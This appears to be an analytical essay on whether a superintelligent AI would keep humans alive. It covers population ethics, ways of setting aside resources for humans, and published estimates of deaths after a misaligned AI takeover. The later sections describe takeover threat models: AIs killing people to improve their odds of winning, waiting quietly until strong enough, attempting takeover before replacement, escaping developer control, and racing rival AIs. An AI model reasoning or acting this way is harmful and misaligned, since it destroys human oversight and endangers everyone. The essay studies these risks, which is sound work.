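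### Making people happy, or making happy people

On a strict person-affecting view, one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for somebody. Killing a happy human to make room for ten super-beneficiaries leaves that human worse off and makes nobody better off than they would otherwise have been. An agent that held this view would therefore spare people who are already alive. It might even give them nearly everything, because, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, they could themselves benefit from faster or happier minds.

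The protection may last for only one generation. If no more humans are born, people alive today who want children would be worse off, but nobody is made worse off by never existing. Shulman and Bostrom add that a choice made now affects which people exist later, so the view offers little protection to generations in the distant future. Once super-beneficiaries exist, they too can be made better or worse off. The philosopher Nicholas Agar has argued that humans have a reason not to create such beings, because of the claims they would have on us.

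Strict views also have a well-known difficulty with future generations. In Hong's version of an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, conserving the environment gives 100 units to people alive today and 100 to a future population. Exploiting it gives people today 110, but a different future population gets only 50. Exploiting it makes nobody worse off than they would otherwise have been, yet most people think we should conserve it.

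Weaker views give existing people extra weight but still count everyone else. In the numerical case, that weight would have to be more than a thousand times the normal weight to save a human. The Arb Research post points out that someone could believe creating happy people is neutral without believing that an act is good only if it benefits somebody. The environmental example counts against only the second belief.

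A strict view is also awkward for a maximising agent. Hong argues that such a view must treat populations containing different people as incomparable rather than equally good. Suppose a world with a digital mind called Super Siri were exactly as good as a world without her. Making Siri happier would then make the first world better than the second, even though it would be better for nobody. But a maximiser has to assign a number to every outcome, and numbers can't represent incomparable outcomes because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

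### Giving groups priority

Hong wants a theory that values only well-being but still condemns replacement. One motivating example is a choice between a nature reserve, which would give 100 polar bears 5 units of well-being each a year, and a shopping mall, which would give 1,000 people 1 unit each but wipe out the bears. The mall produces twice as much well-being, but many people would choose the reserve. Hong explains this by saying that benefits matter more when they go to a worse-off *group*.

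The value of an outcome under group prioritarianism is

$$O=g\big(w_s(x_s)\big)+g\big(w_h(x_h)\big),$$

where $x_s$ and $x_h$ are the shares of resources that go to super-beneficiaries and humans, $w_s$ and $w_h$ turn those shares into each group's total well-being, and $g$ rises ever more slowly as that total grows. Suppose $g$ is the square root and super-beneficiaries are $k$ times as efficient as humans. If humans get a fraction $x$ of the resources, the agent maximises

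$$\sqrt{k(1-x)}+\sqrt{x},\qquad\text{which is highest at}\qquad x=\frac{1}{k+1}.$$

Humans get about 0.1 per cent if $k$ is 1,000 and 0.01 per cent if it is 10,000. With a logarithm instead of a square root, humans get half, however efficient the others are.

A maximiser with this goal would give humans their share willingly, because any other split would be worse by its own standard. The fraction also stays the same as the agent gets richer, so this is a moral version of relative concern. Even a $g$ that flattens very slowly would leave humans enough. If $g$ raised well-being to the power 0.9 and $k$ were 1,000, humans would get only $10^{-27}$ of the total, but on Ord's figures that fraction of all the starlight within reach is about 200 times the sunlight Earth receives.

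These results leave out the past, which Hong thinks should count because an oppressed group may still deserve reparations after its members have caught up. But counting the past also means counting the well-being humans have already had. With the square root and $k$ at 1,000, the agent would give humans more resources only if super-beneficiaries were going to have over a million times as much well-being as humans have ever had. An agent with billions of galaxies could expect this, so greater resources favour humans in this case. The agent could also let humanity die out and restart it from stored genomes a billion years later, because the formula counts only the group's total and so doesn't protect any particular human.

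The verdict also depends on what counts as a group. The theory becomes the total view if everyone belongs to one group, and ordinary prioritarianism if each individual is a separate group. Hong suggests that the relevant groups are those that help explain large differences in well-being. Shulman and Bostrom expect some digital minds to differ from one another more than a human mind differs from a cat's. If digital minds formed 1,000 equally efficient groups, the human share under the square-root function would fall from a thousandth to about a millionth.

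Hong accepts that we can't settle which groups matter without first asking which ways of sharing resources seem better. That is a reasonable way to build a theory, but it limits how persuasive the theory can be. Someone who doubts that humans should get a share can equally doubt that the distinction between humans and super-beneficiaries matters.

The formula also seems to give a higher score when people are divided into more groups. With the square root, one group with 1,000 units scores about 31.6, while two groups with just under 500 units each score almost 44.7 together. A government could apparently improve the world by mildly oppressing bald people until they became a separate group. Hong avoids this by making outcomes that contain different groups incomparable. Creating a group through oppression then doesn't improve the world, but Hong admits that it doesn't make the world worse either.

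On this principle, a world with only humans is neither better nor worse than one that humans share with super-beneficiaries. But once both groups exist, every possible future includes a human group, even if humans later die out, so the futures can be compared. On Hong's theory, it is then better for super-beneficiaries to share the world with humans than to replace them.

Hong also worries about a case with a few extremely happy royals and an enormous number of people whose lives are barely worth living. If $g$ levels off sharply enough, adding one moderately happy royal could do more good than doubling the well-being of the masses. This can't happen with the square root or the logarithm, because doubling a huge total still adds a lot. But with the square root, giving 100 units of well-being to royals who have 10,000 would do more good than giving 900,000 to masses who have a trillion. Hong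 accepts some such results for the sake of human survival, and does not claim that the theory is the most plausible.

### Setting a part aside

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines an AI that aims to do what is morally right and discovers that this means producing the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. It would turn everything within reach into hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, and we would probably all die. Bostrom would prefer to set aside a preserve for humans and other animals, "say the Milky Way". On Ord's figures, the Milky Way accounts for about a billionth of the starlight within reach.

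Bostrom called the result "nearly-as-great" in fractional terms, and thought one could choose it while still putting great weight on morality. The mathematician Olle Häggström disagrees in *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014), arguing that the choice affects only the Milky Way, so the hedonium elsewhere is irrelevant. He compares counting it to a murderer pleading that seven billion other people are still alive. If the galaxy could hold $10^{45}$ even happier beings instead of $10^{24}$, he argues, choosing the preserve would be by far the most immoral act ever committed on this planet. Häggström nevertheless shares Bostrom's intuitive preference for the preserve.

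Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies:

- A gives humans all the resources.
- B gives super-beneficiaries all the resources.
- C gives super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent.

Policy C is about 99.99 per cent as good as B on the total view, and they suggest that it may be more than 90 per cent as good as A for humans. The Arb Research post criticises them for not explaining the second figure. Presumably they assume that each addition to people's wealth benefits them less than the last. If the benefit grows with the logarithm of wealth, and we count from the 12 trillion watts humanity uses today, 0.01 per cent of the starlight within reach provides about 88 per cent of the benefit of having it all. If the benefit grows with the square root of wealth, that share provides only about 1 per cent.

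Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest minimum shares for a good outcome in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*. They consider giving each person at least a quadrillionth of all accessible resources. For eight billion people, this comes to 8 millionths of the total, or some 160,000 galaxies on Ord's count. They think there is a plausible but weaker case for giving humanity as a whole about 10 per cent. They also point out that total views count value equally wherever and whenever it occurs, so whatever influence these views get could mostly apply to distant galaxies in the far future, and humans could keep what is nearby.

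In *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, Baum and Owe (2022) propose preserving Earth and its surroundings for existing forms of life and turning the rest of the reachable universe into whatever has the most moral value. The preserved region could be as small as Earth's vicinity or as large as the Milky Way. Life from Earth would not expand beyond the preserved region, a loss that Yudkowsky and Soares regard as a tragedy.

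Their main argument is that both sides would get nearly everything they want. The division might also prevent a war between people who want to build such technology and people who fear it. It also provides some insurance. If an AI misunderstood its instructions and filled the galaxies with worthless smiley faces, Earth would still have valuable life, provided the boundary held.

Baum and Owe consider several objections. One is that someone who wants the most value possible will want to transform Earth too, which Baum and Owe admit they can't definitively refute. Others would leave the whole universe in its natural state, but Baum and Owe think a living planet is clearly better than a dead one. Humans might instead live among the superior beings, perhaps as pets, though Baum and Owe suspect those beings would enjoy Earth more as a nature reserve. Finally, if either plan has any chance of producing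 infinite value, adding or subtracting Earth may not change the total. They leave this problem unresolved and call the overall case strong but not definitive.

### Why "almost as good" is not enough

A maximiser chooses the best option, even when another is 99.99 per cent as good. On the total view, the resources that policy C leaves to humans could have supported vastly more well-being, since 0.01 per cent of 20 billion galaxies is two million galaxies. A strict total-view agent would therefore choose B, however small the human share. This is the same corner solution as in the paperclip case, except that the agent maximises well-being.

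So the agent needs some other reason to choose C. One possibility is that preserving existing life has value of its own. Baum and Owe suggest that this value might outweigh that of transforming Earth but not that of transforming lifeless planets. The division would then be the best outcome and not merely a compromise, but the agent would need a broader goal than maximising total well-being.

The agent might also be bound by a rule against taking someone's possessions just because another person would benefit more from them. Shulman and Bostrom note that many non-utilitarians think such taking is wrong. The agent would then leave humans what they already own, but ordinary demands for fairness might still leave them with too little. If fast-multiplying digital minds had an equal right to a basic income, the payment could fall below what a human needs to survive. The Arb Research author replies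 that equality needn't mean identical payments, since disabled people already receive benefits that others don't. Greater need can justify larger payments to humans, but super-beneficiaries could also argue that they would gain far more from the money.

### Expected value and bargaining between theories

The agent might also be unsure which moral theory is true. Let $p$ be its confidence in the total view, and suppose the only other view it considers is one that values what humans get. The table scores each policy from 0 to 1 on each view, in proportion to the value of the resources on that view. The scores use Hong's efficiency ratio of 1,000 and Shulman and Bostrom's figure of 90 per cent.

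| Policy | Total view | Human-centred view |
|---|---|---|
| A: all to humans | 0.001 | 1 |
| B: all to super-beneficiaries | 1 | 0 |
| C: 0.01 per cent to humans | 0.9999 | 0.9 |

A popular approach, maximising expected choiceworthiness, weights each theory's score by the agent's confidence in that theory and adds up the results. If both scales count equally, C scores higher than B unless the agent is more than about 99.99 per cent confident in the total view.

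But should both scales count equally? A total utilitarian might object that far more is at stake on the total view. Let $S$ be how many times more a point on that scale is worth. C then beats B only if

$$0.9(1-p)>0.0001\,pS.$$

Bostrom's estimate of $10^{38}$ digital minds in the Virgo Supercluster is $10^{28}$ times a population of ten billion. If $S$ were that large, the agent would choose B even if it thought the total view had only a one in a trillion chance of being true. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that some ways of handling moral uncertainty have this result, but find it more plausible to set something aside for existing humans.

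Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, explore an alternative in which the agent treats moral theories like people negotiating a deal. They apply Nash's bargaining rule, with the agent's confidence in each theory as its bargaining strength, so the agent chooses the option with the highest value of

$$(u_T-d_T)^p\,(u_H-d_H)^{1-p},$$

where $u_T$ and $u_H$ are the scores on the two views and $d_T$ and $d_H$ are what each would get if the negotiations failed. Multiplying all of one theory's scores by $S$ multiplies every option's result by the same amount, so the size of the stakes can't change the choice.

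If failure to reach a bargain would leave each theory with its worst score in the table, bargaining selects C whenever the agent's confidence in the total view is between about 10 and 99.99 per cent. Above that range, it selects a lottery between B and C, which still gives humans some chance of getting their slice.

The agent could also choose the size of humans' share. If the human-centred view is also linear in resources, and both theories would get nothing without a deal, humans get the fraction $1-p$. An agent 99 per cent confident in the total view would leave them 1 per cent, or 200 million galaxies. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, similarly describes a bargain in which representatives of each theory receive resources in proportion to the agent's confidence in that theory. *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* considers the same kind of division for a charitable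 donor, with 60 per cent of the donations going to global health.

Humans' share depends heavily on what happens if there is no deal, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say it is unclear how to decide this for theories in one agent's mind. If the agent would simply follow the total view when negotiations failed, that theory would have nothing to gain from negotiating and humans would get nothing. Another option is a random dictator, which picks one theory to decide everything, with each theory's chance equal to the agent's confidence in it. At 99 per cent confidence in the total view, this would give that view an expected score of about 0.99 and the human-centred view 0.01, and both would do better under C.

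Expected choiceworthiness can produce similar compromises if the agent puts the theories on a common scale, as the table does. In a 2019 draft of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred at least one version of expected choiceworthiness over bargaining. The published version leaves open which approach is better.

### Keeping the bargain

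An agent that compromises because it is uncertain may later become certain. If it became completely convinced of the total view, $p$ would be 1 and both methods would select B. Humans would then lose their slice, unless the agent had already bound itself to its earlier decision.

People could face a similar problem if they struck the bargain before anyone knew who would control the future. With an even chance of A or B, the expected score is about 0.5 on both the total view and the human-centred view, so both sides should prefer a guarantee of C. But if supporters of the total view won, they could gain another 0.01 per cent by breaking the agreement. Humans would be more tempted, since on Shulman and Bostrom's figure they could gain 10 per cent by switching from C to A.

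Bostrom and Shulman suggest that AIs they call treaty bots could enforce permanent agreements. Two parties that distrust each other could build one together, or the less capable party could design it and the more capable one inspect it. Building it together fails if either party can hide a flaw from the other, and leaving the design to the less capable party fails if that party can't build a good enough enforcer. Humans negotiating with a superintelligence would probably have both problems, so they would be much safer settling the terms before it surpassed them.

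The agreement would also have to last in a society that changes extremely fast. If digital minds thought a thousand times faster than we do and had one revolution in every century of their own experience, a person living 80 years would see 800 revolutions. Digital minds might also gain political control without a revolution, since they could easily outnumber human voters.

Shulman and Bostrom propose creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold the agreement and pass that commitment on to their successors. To test whether this would be fair, they ask what we would accept among humans. If people could make a baby every few minutes from garden waste, most societies would probably limit births, and if people could copy themselves, the copies might have to share a single vote. We also protect minorities that need expensive support, such as disabled people and white rhinos.

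Designing new minds to agree to the arrangement is harder to justify. Parents teach their children to respect existing institutions, but many people would object if parents engineered that respect into an embryo's genes.

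## Could humans die even if keeping them is cheap, and how likely is survival?

Before an agent can decide what to do with billions of galaxies, it has to take control of Earth, and it may kill people in the process. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt considers deaths from the struggle for power, from industrial expansion, and from an AI that wants to kill people. An extremely small motive to keep humans alive might prevent most deaths from industrial expansion, but he thinks it would probably do little to restrain an AI that was fighting humans or wanted to harm them.

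### Humans as opponents

If killing people raises an agent's chance of winning by one in a million, its expected gain is a millionth of everything it hopes to own. An agent willing to give up only a billionth of its resources for humans would kill them, because the gain is a thousand times larger than what it would give up to spare them. An agent willing to give up a thousandth would spare them unless killing them improved its chances by more than one in a thousand. Greenblatt counts anything above a thousandth as a large motive, and thinks there is perhaps a 30 per cent chance that an AI would have one.

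Weak agents are more dangerous in this respect than strong ones. In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano suggested that a weak AI might carry out threats to make people back down, or might have no reliable way to stop humans endangering it except killing them. Greenblatt also expects more deaths if AIs are less powerful. He adds that an AI without total dominance might kill people after taking over, to keep its power, and that failed takeover attempts could kill many people.

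An AI might attempt a takeover even when it expects to fail. *Quick polls on AGI doom* (2025), a set of polls on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that developers usually replace a model fairly soon, so the model may have little to lose by trying. A model that had escaped its developers' control could wait until it was strong enough to win without violence.

Greenblatt takes some comfort from human coups, which typically kill a small fraction of a country's people. Critics commenting on the Redwood Research notes replied that coup leaders want a population to rule. He answered that some countries get most of their wealth from minerals and need few citizens. But the rulers of those countries still have to sell the minerals to foreigners, who may impose sanctions after a massacre. An AI that planned to take over the world would have no such customers.

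His argument about timing is stronger. An AI that killed many people early would provoke a stronger response and make the outcome less predictable than if it kept gaining power quietly. Once it could kill people at little risk to itself, it would have little need to. In *AI 2027*, for example, the killing comes at the end and barely affects the AI's chances. The AI might also want human allies during the transition. This all assumes that the AI has time to wait, and it may not if its developers are about to replace it or a rival is catching up.

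### A few days' lead

Christiano thought conflict between powerful AIs was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. If every AI grows a couple of days later, together they lose almost nothing, but an AI that grows that much later than its rivals may end up with a much smaller share.

Suppose two agents send equally fast ships from the Solar System to the same 17.5 billion galaxies, and whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it. If both agents pause for five days to get people to safety, about 0.04 of a galaxy moves out of reach. If only one pauses, it reaches every galaxy five days after the other agent and gets none of them.

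The agents might instead fight over the galaxies or divide them according to strength. Let each agent's industry double every $T$ days, and let one pause for $d$ days while the other keeps growing. A simple formula for contests gives the agent that paused a share of

$$\frac{1}{1+2^{md/T}},$$

where $m$ measures how strongly a lead in industry affects the result. If $m$ is 1, the agents divide everything in proportion to their industry. If it is 10, a modest lead is nearly decisive. The table assumes that industry doubles every 30 days.

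| Who pauses | Result of a 5-day pause | Result of a 30-day pause |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents | Half each; 0.04 of a galaxy lost in total | Half each; a quarter of a galaxy lost in total |
| One agent, $m=1$ | It gets 47 per cent | It gets 33 per cent |
| One agent, $m=10$ | It gets 24 per cent | It gets 0.1 per cent |
| One agent, first arrival keeps the galaxy | It gets nothing | It gets nothing |

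Even when $m$ is 1, an agent willing to give up a billionth of its share for humans could pause on its own for less than a hundredth of a second, so it could not wait through Greenblatt's month for moving people into shelters.

The two agents could avoid this by agreeing to pause together. If only one of them cared about humans, it could give the other a galaxy in exchange for waiting a month, and the other would gain more than it lost by waiting. Greenblatt therefore treats a race as fatal only if the AIs cannot coordinate and protecting humans would cause any one of them to lose a substantial share. He notes that a single AI intent on fast expansion could cause the damage even if the others had no interest in expanding fast, unless they made a deal with that AI or fought it.

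A commenter on Soares's post thought AIs could usually agree to divide the universe, because their preferences are unlikely to be exactly opposed. Another doubted that AIs would find this easier than people do. An agreement between AIs could also leave humans out. Someone else in the discussion observed that the colonial powers fought one another constantly and still took over other peoples' land.

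Soares does not expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. There would then be no race, and an AI so far ahead would have less to fear from humans. So although his view is more pessimistic overall, this part of it favours human survival, provided the winning AI cares about humans at all.

### Unfriendly goals and missed deadlines

An agent could also have goals that are incompatible with people living on Earth, or living at all. Christiano's examples include an AI that wants to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre and one that doesn't like humans very much. He thought such goals were more likely to cause extinction than complete indifference.

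Greenblatt thinks an AI is unlikely to actively want to kill most people. He also considers that it might harm humans to pressure someone who cares about them, or because another party paid it to carry out a threat. He thinks such threats would probably lead to outcomes worse than death.

Humans could be harder to save if an AI also cared about other animals. A reader of the Redwood Research notes imagined an AI that cared about whales and chimpanzees as much as people. It would have to rescue far more creatures, many of which depend on complicated ecosystems, so a plan that protected most humans would take much more of its resources. Greenblatt accepted the point, but replied that an AI would more naturally care about human preferences.

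Greenblatt thinks simple neglect is possible but unlikely. It is dangerous because industrial growth kills people unless the agent prevents it. If an agent's energy use doubled every year, its waste heat would make Earth unliveable in about a decade. An agent that kept putting more urgent work ahead of building shelters could miss that deadline even if it intended to build them. A war would make this more likely, since every factory would have a more urgent use.

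### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt estimated in 2025 how many people would die if misaligned AIs took over. He calls AIs misaligned if they act flagrantly against their developers' intentions. He defines a takeover as AIs gaining effectively all power, other than through deals with humans that they largely honour. All the figures in the table are conditional on such a takeover.

| Cause | Chance that a large fraction of people die | Chance of extinction | Average share of people who die |
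|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | About 30% |
| Hostile motives | 8% | 4% | No separate figure |
| Takeover itself, if industrial expansion does not cause extinction | No separate figure | 5% | 25% |
| All causes | No separate figure | About 25% | About 50% |

For industrial expansion, Greenblatt starts from an 85 per cent chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep humans alive, whether its own or one that others supply through trade. He gives a 20 per cent chance that such a motive isn't enough, because the AI is impatient, caught in a race or negligent. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives 0.68, which he rounds to a 70 per cent chance that the AI has such a motive and that it is enough.

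He then cuts the 20 per cent to 15 because the motive might be large, and a large motive would probably overcome those obstacles. This raises the result to 72 per cent. He adds a little more because some AIs might not want to expand quickly, and ends with roughly a 75 per cent chance of avoiding mass death from industrial expansion.

If the three causes are independent, the overall chance of extinction is

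$$1-(0.85\times0.96\times0.95)\approx0.22,$$

which Greenblatt puts at about 25 per cent. In the remaining 75 per cent of cases, he expects 35 per cent of people to die on average. The expected share of deaths is therefore

$$0.25+0.75\times0.35\approx0.51.$$

This is an average over very different outcomes, and Greenblatt is not predicting that half of humanity will die.

The chance of extinction depends mostly on whether the AI has any motive to keep humans. Greenblatt's 15 per cent chance of extinction from industrial expansion matches the 15 per cent chance that the motive is missing. Lowering the chance of a motive from 85 to 50 per cent would raise the formula's total chance of extinction from 22 to 54 per cent. Doubling the chance of extinction from the takeover itself, from 5 to 10 per cent, would raise the total only from 22 to 27 per cent.

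The struggle for power has a larger effect on the number of deaths. If it killed half of all people on average instead of a quarter, the expected share of people who die would rise from about half to about two thirds.

One reader of the Redwood Research notes accepted the basic argument but put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. The reader gave about 1 per cent to preferences from training, 1 per cent to trade with other branches of reality, and most of the rest to aliens. With a 12.5 per cent chance of a motive, Greenblatt's formula gives an 89 per cent chance of extinction. The reader's and Greenblatt's estimates can differ by a factor of about four even if they agree about how resources work.

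Greenblatt later became less optimistic. In a comment on the Redwood Research notes, he put the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity at maybe 35 per cent, and the chance of something like extinction at maybe 25 per cent. With his other figures unchanged, that would raise the chance of extinction from all causes to about 32 per cent.

In the same comment, Greenblatt gave about a 35 per cent chance that AIs would care enough for their own reasons to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on humans. He gave a 75 per cent chance that trade would provide the incentive, if the AIs care about such trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be 84 per cent, close to his original 85. But the conditions on the 75 per cent are large, and Greenblatt agrees that the two chances are linked. If humans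 turned out on reflection not to care about rescuing one another, he would expect less from both trade and the AIs' own kindness.

### Other estimates

Christiano's 2023 estimate is close to Greenblatt's. Christiano thought an AI takeover was "reasonably likely" to involve billions of deaths, with a probability nearer 50 than 99 per cent. Billions of deaths need not mean extinction, since several billion people could survive.

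A commenter in the same discussion gave a 50 per cent chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 per cent of people, then said after more thought that it felt more like a third, and later edited the estimate to 20 per cent. The commenter made the first change without new evidence about AI, which suggests that people's estimates are not firm.

Levin argued in 2026 that a takeover would probably kill either few people or nearly everyone. He expects people to fight back desperately if an AI's growth threatens to boil the oceans. They might defeat it early, but if they failed, the AI would have good reason to kill the survivors. He adds that armies, hospitals and power grids limit deaths until they collapse, and then deaths can rise suddenly. He compares this with airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

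These are good reasons to doubt that a moderate death toll is likely, but a loose analogy with plane crashes cannot show how unlikely it is. An agent might also disarm people without killing them all, particularly if it were much stronger than them. Greenblatt's average of 50 per cent doesn't require many outcomes in which half of humanity dies.

Levin gives a 29 per cent chance that superintelligence causes extinction or leaves a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, an 8 per cent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and a 63 per cent chance that it kills fewer than 1 per cent. He says this implies expected deaths of about 89 per cent if there is a takeover. That is much higher than Greenblatt's 50 per cent, but the comparison may be misleading. The 89 per cent figure follows if about half of people die in the middle cases and none of the 63 per cent involves a takeover.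 If takeovers accounted for 29 of those 63 percentage points, expected deaths after a takeover would fall to 50 per cent, the same as Greenblatt's figure.

In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone, though they add that the book's title does not express complete certainty. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which both men co-wrote, also calls extinction the expected outcome of building superintelligence with anything like current methods.

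Soares was less certain in the comments under his own post, where he said he wasn't arguing with high confidence against humanity getting a small future on a spare asteroid turned into a computer, in an alien zoo or even around a star. Some of these futures would still count as extinction by his stricter definition of death.

Surveys offer little help. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, twelve people estimated the chance of mass loss of life given artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can. Their median estimate was 15 per cent, which was not conditional on a takeover. The median was also 15 per cent for humans losing power without mass deaths. Together, these suggest that about half of takeovers would kill people on a huge scale, but medians can't strictly be added, and the later questions had only five to seven answers.

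*AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) estimates how likely AI takeover and human extinction are, using past events that might resemble them. The results suggested that the share of the world AI would control, on average, is much higher than the probability of human extinction. Freitas Groff called the exercise rough and said it required many subjective choices, including which events to count.

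Most of the figures in the news are for the overall chance of extinction, not the chance given a takeover. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10 per cent. To agree with him, someone who accepted Greenblatt's 25 per cent chance of extinction given a takeover would have to put the chance of a takeover in that time above 40 per cent. Someone who thought a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone would need only a little over 10 per cent.

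Christiano's recent warnings are also mostly about takeover. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk at 4 per cent over one year and 15 per cent over three, and called these numbers subjective beliefs. He wrote that "most people could die" if humanity permanently lost control of superintelligence. Two months later, in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he said the risk of a takeover within a year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent.

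That November he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as saying it was "reasonably likely many people would die" during a takeover, or soon afterwards if Earth became uninhabitable. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, reports that he called an AI accident the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. The most likely cause can still have a probability well below 50 per cent, because heart disease, cancer and other causes share the rest. Neither remark means that AI will probably kill most people, although the subheading of *Driverless* says it will.

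All of these numbers are judgements, and there is no record of past takeovers to check them against. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent, called such estimates wild guesses and gut feelings in remarks quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Greenblatt's estimate is more useful than a bare percentage because it shows where people disagree. Replacing his 85 per cent with 12.5 per cent changes the forecast far more than settling whether shelters would take a month or a year.

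### Does the answer change what people should do?

Greenblatt thinks people who already worry about AI takeover should act much the same whether they expect it to kill 25 or 90 per cent of humanity. Christiano considered the chance of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it was 10, 50 or 90 per cent, and said he cared a lot about humanity building a flourishing civilisation as well as surviving.

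They and Soares agree that a small, powerless population would be a terrible result. If ten thousand people survived in a shelter, more than 99.999 per cent of humanity would have died. Even if all eight billion lived and the agent gave them a billionth of its resources, the agent would still decide what happened everywhere else. Soares said the odds of humans being kept on an asteroid or in a zoo mattered little to him compared with securing the rest of the universe for a wonderful future.

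Not everyone values that future so highly. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, about 80 per cent of the 21 people who answered the relevant question did not count a loss of human power as doom. The poll's author did, but would accept up to an 80 per cent chance of doom, because most of that chance was of fairly mild disempowerment in which AI might still help to end poverty and ageing. The author also wanted developers to pause once they reached AGI. For somebody with these values, the odds of survival after a takeover could decide whether building AGI is acceptable. Those odds would matter much less to the median respondent, who rejected building AGI at a 1 per cent chance of doom.

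The odds also affect what campaigners can honestly tell the public. In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Shulman compared exaggerating the risk of death to climate activists falsely saying that a missed emissions target will soon kill everyone. Soares denied that his warnings were misleading. He also disputed that most people care mainly about pleasant lives for themselves and their loved ones, and guessed that those who say so would change their minds on reflection. Even if he is right about that, people have to decide now, with the values they have, how much risk to accept, and many would want to know whether their families are likely to live.
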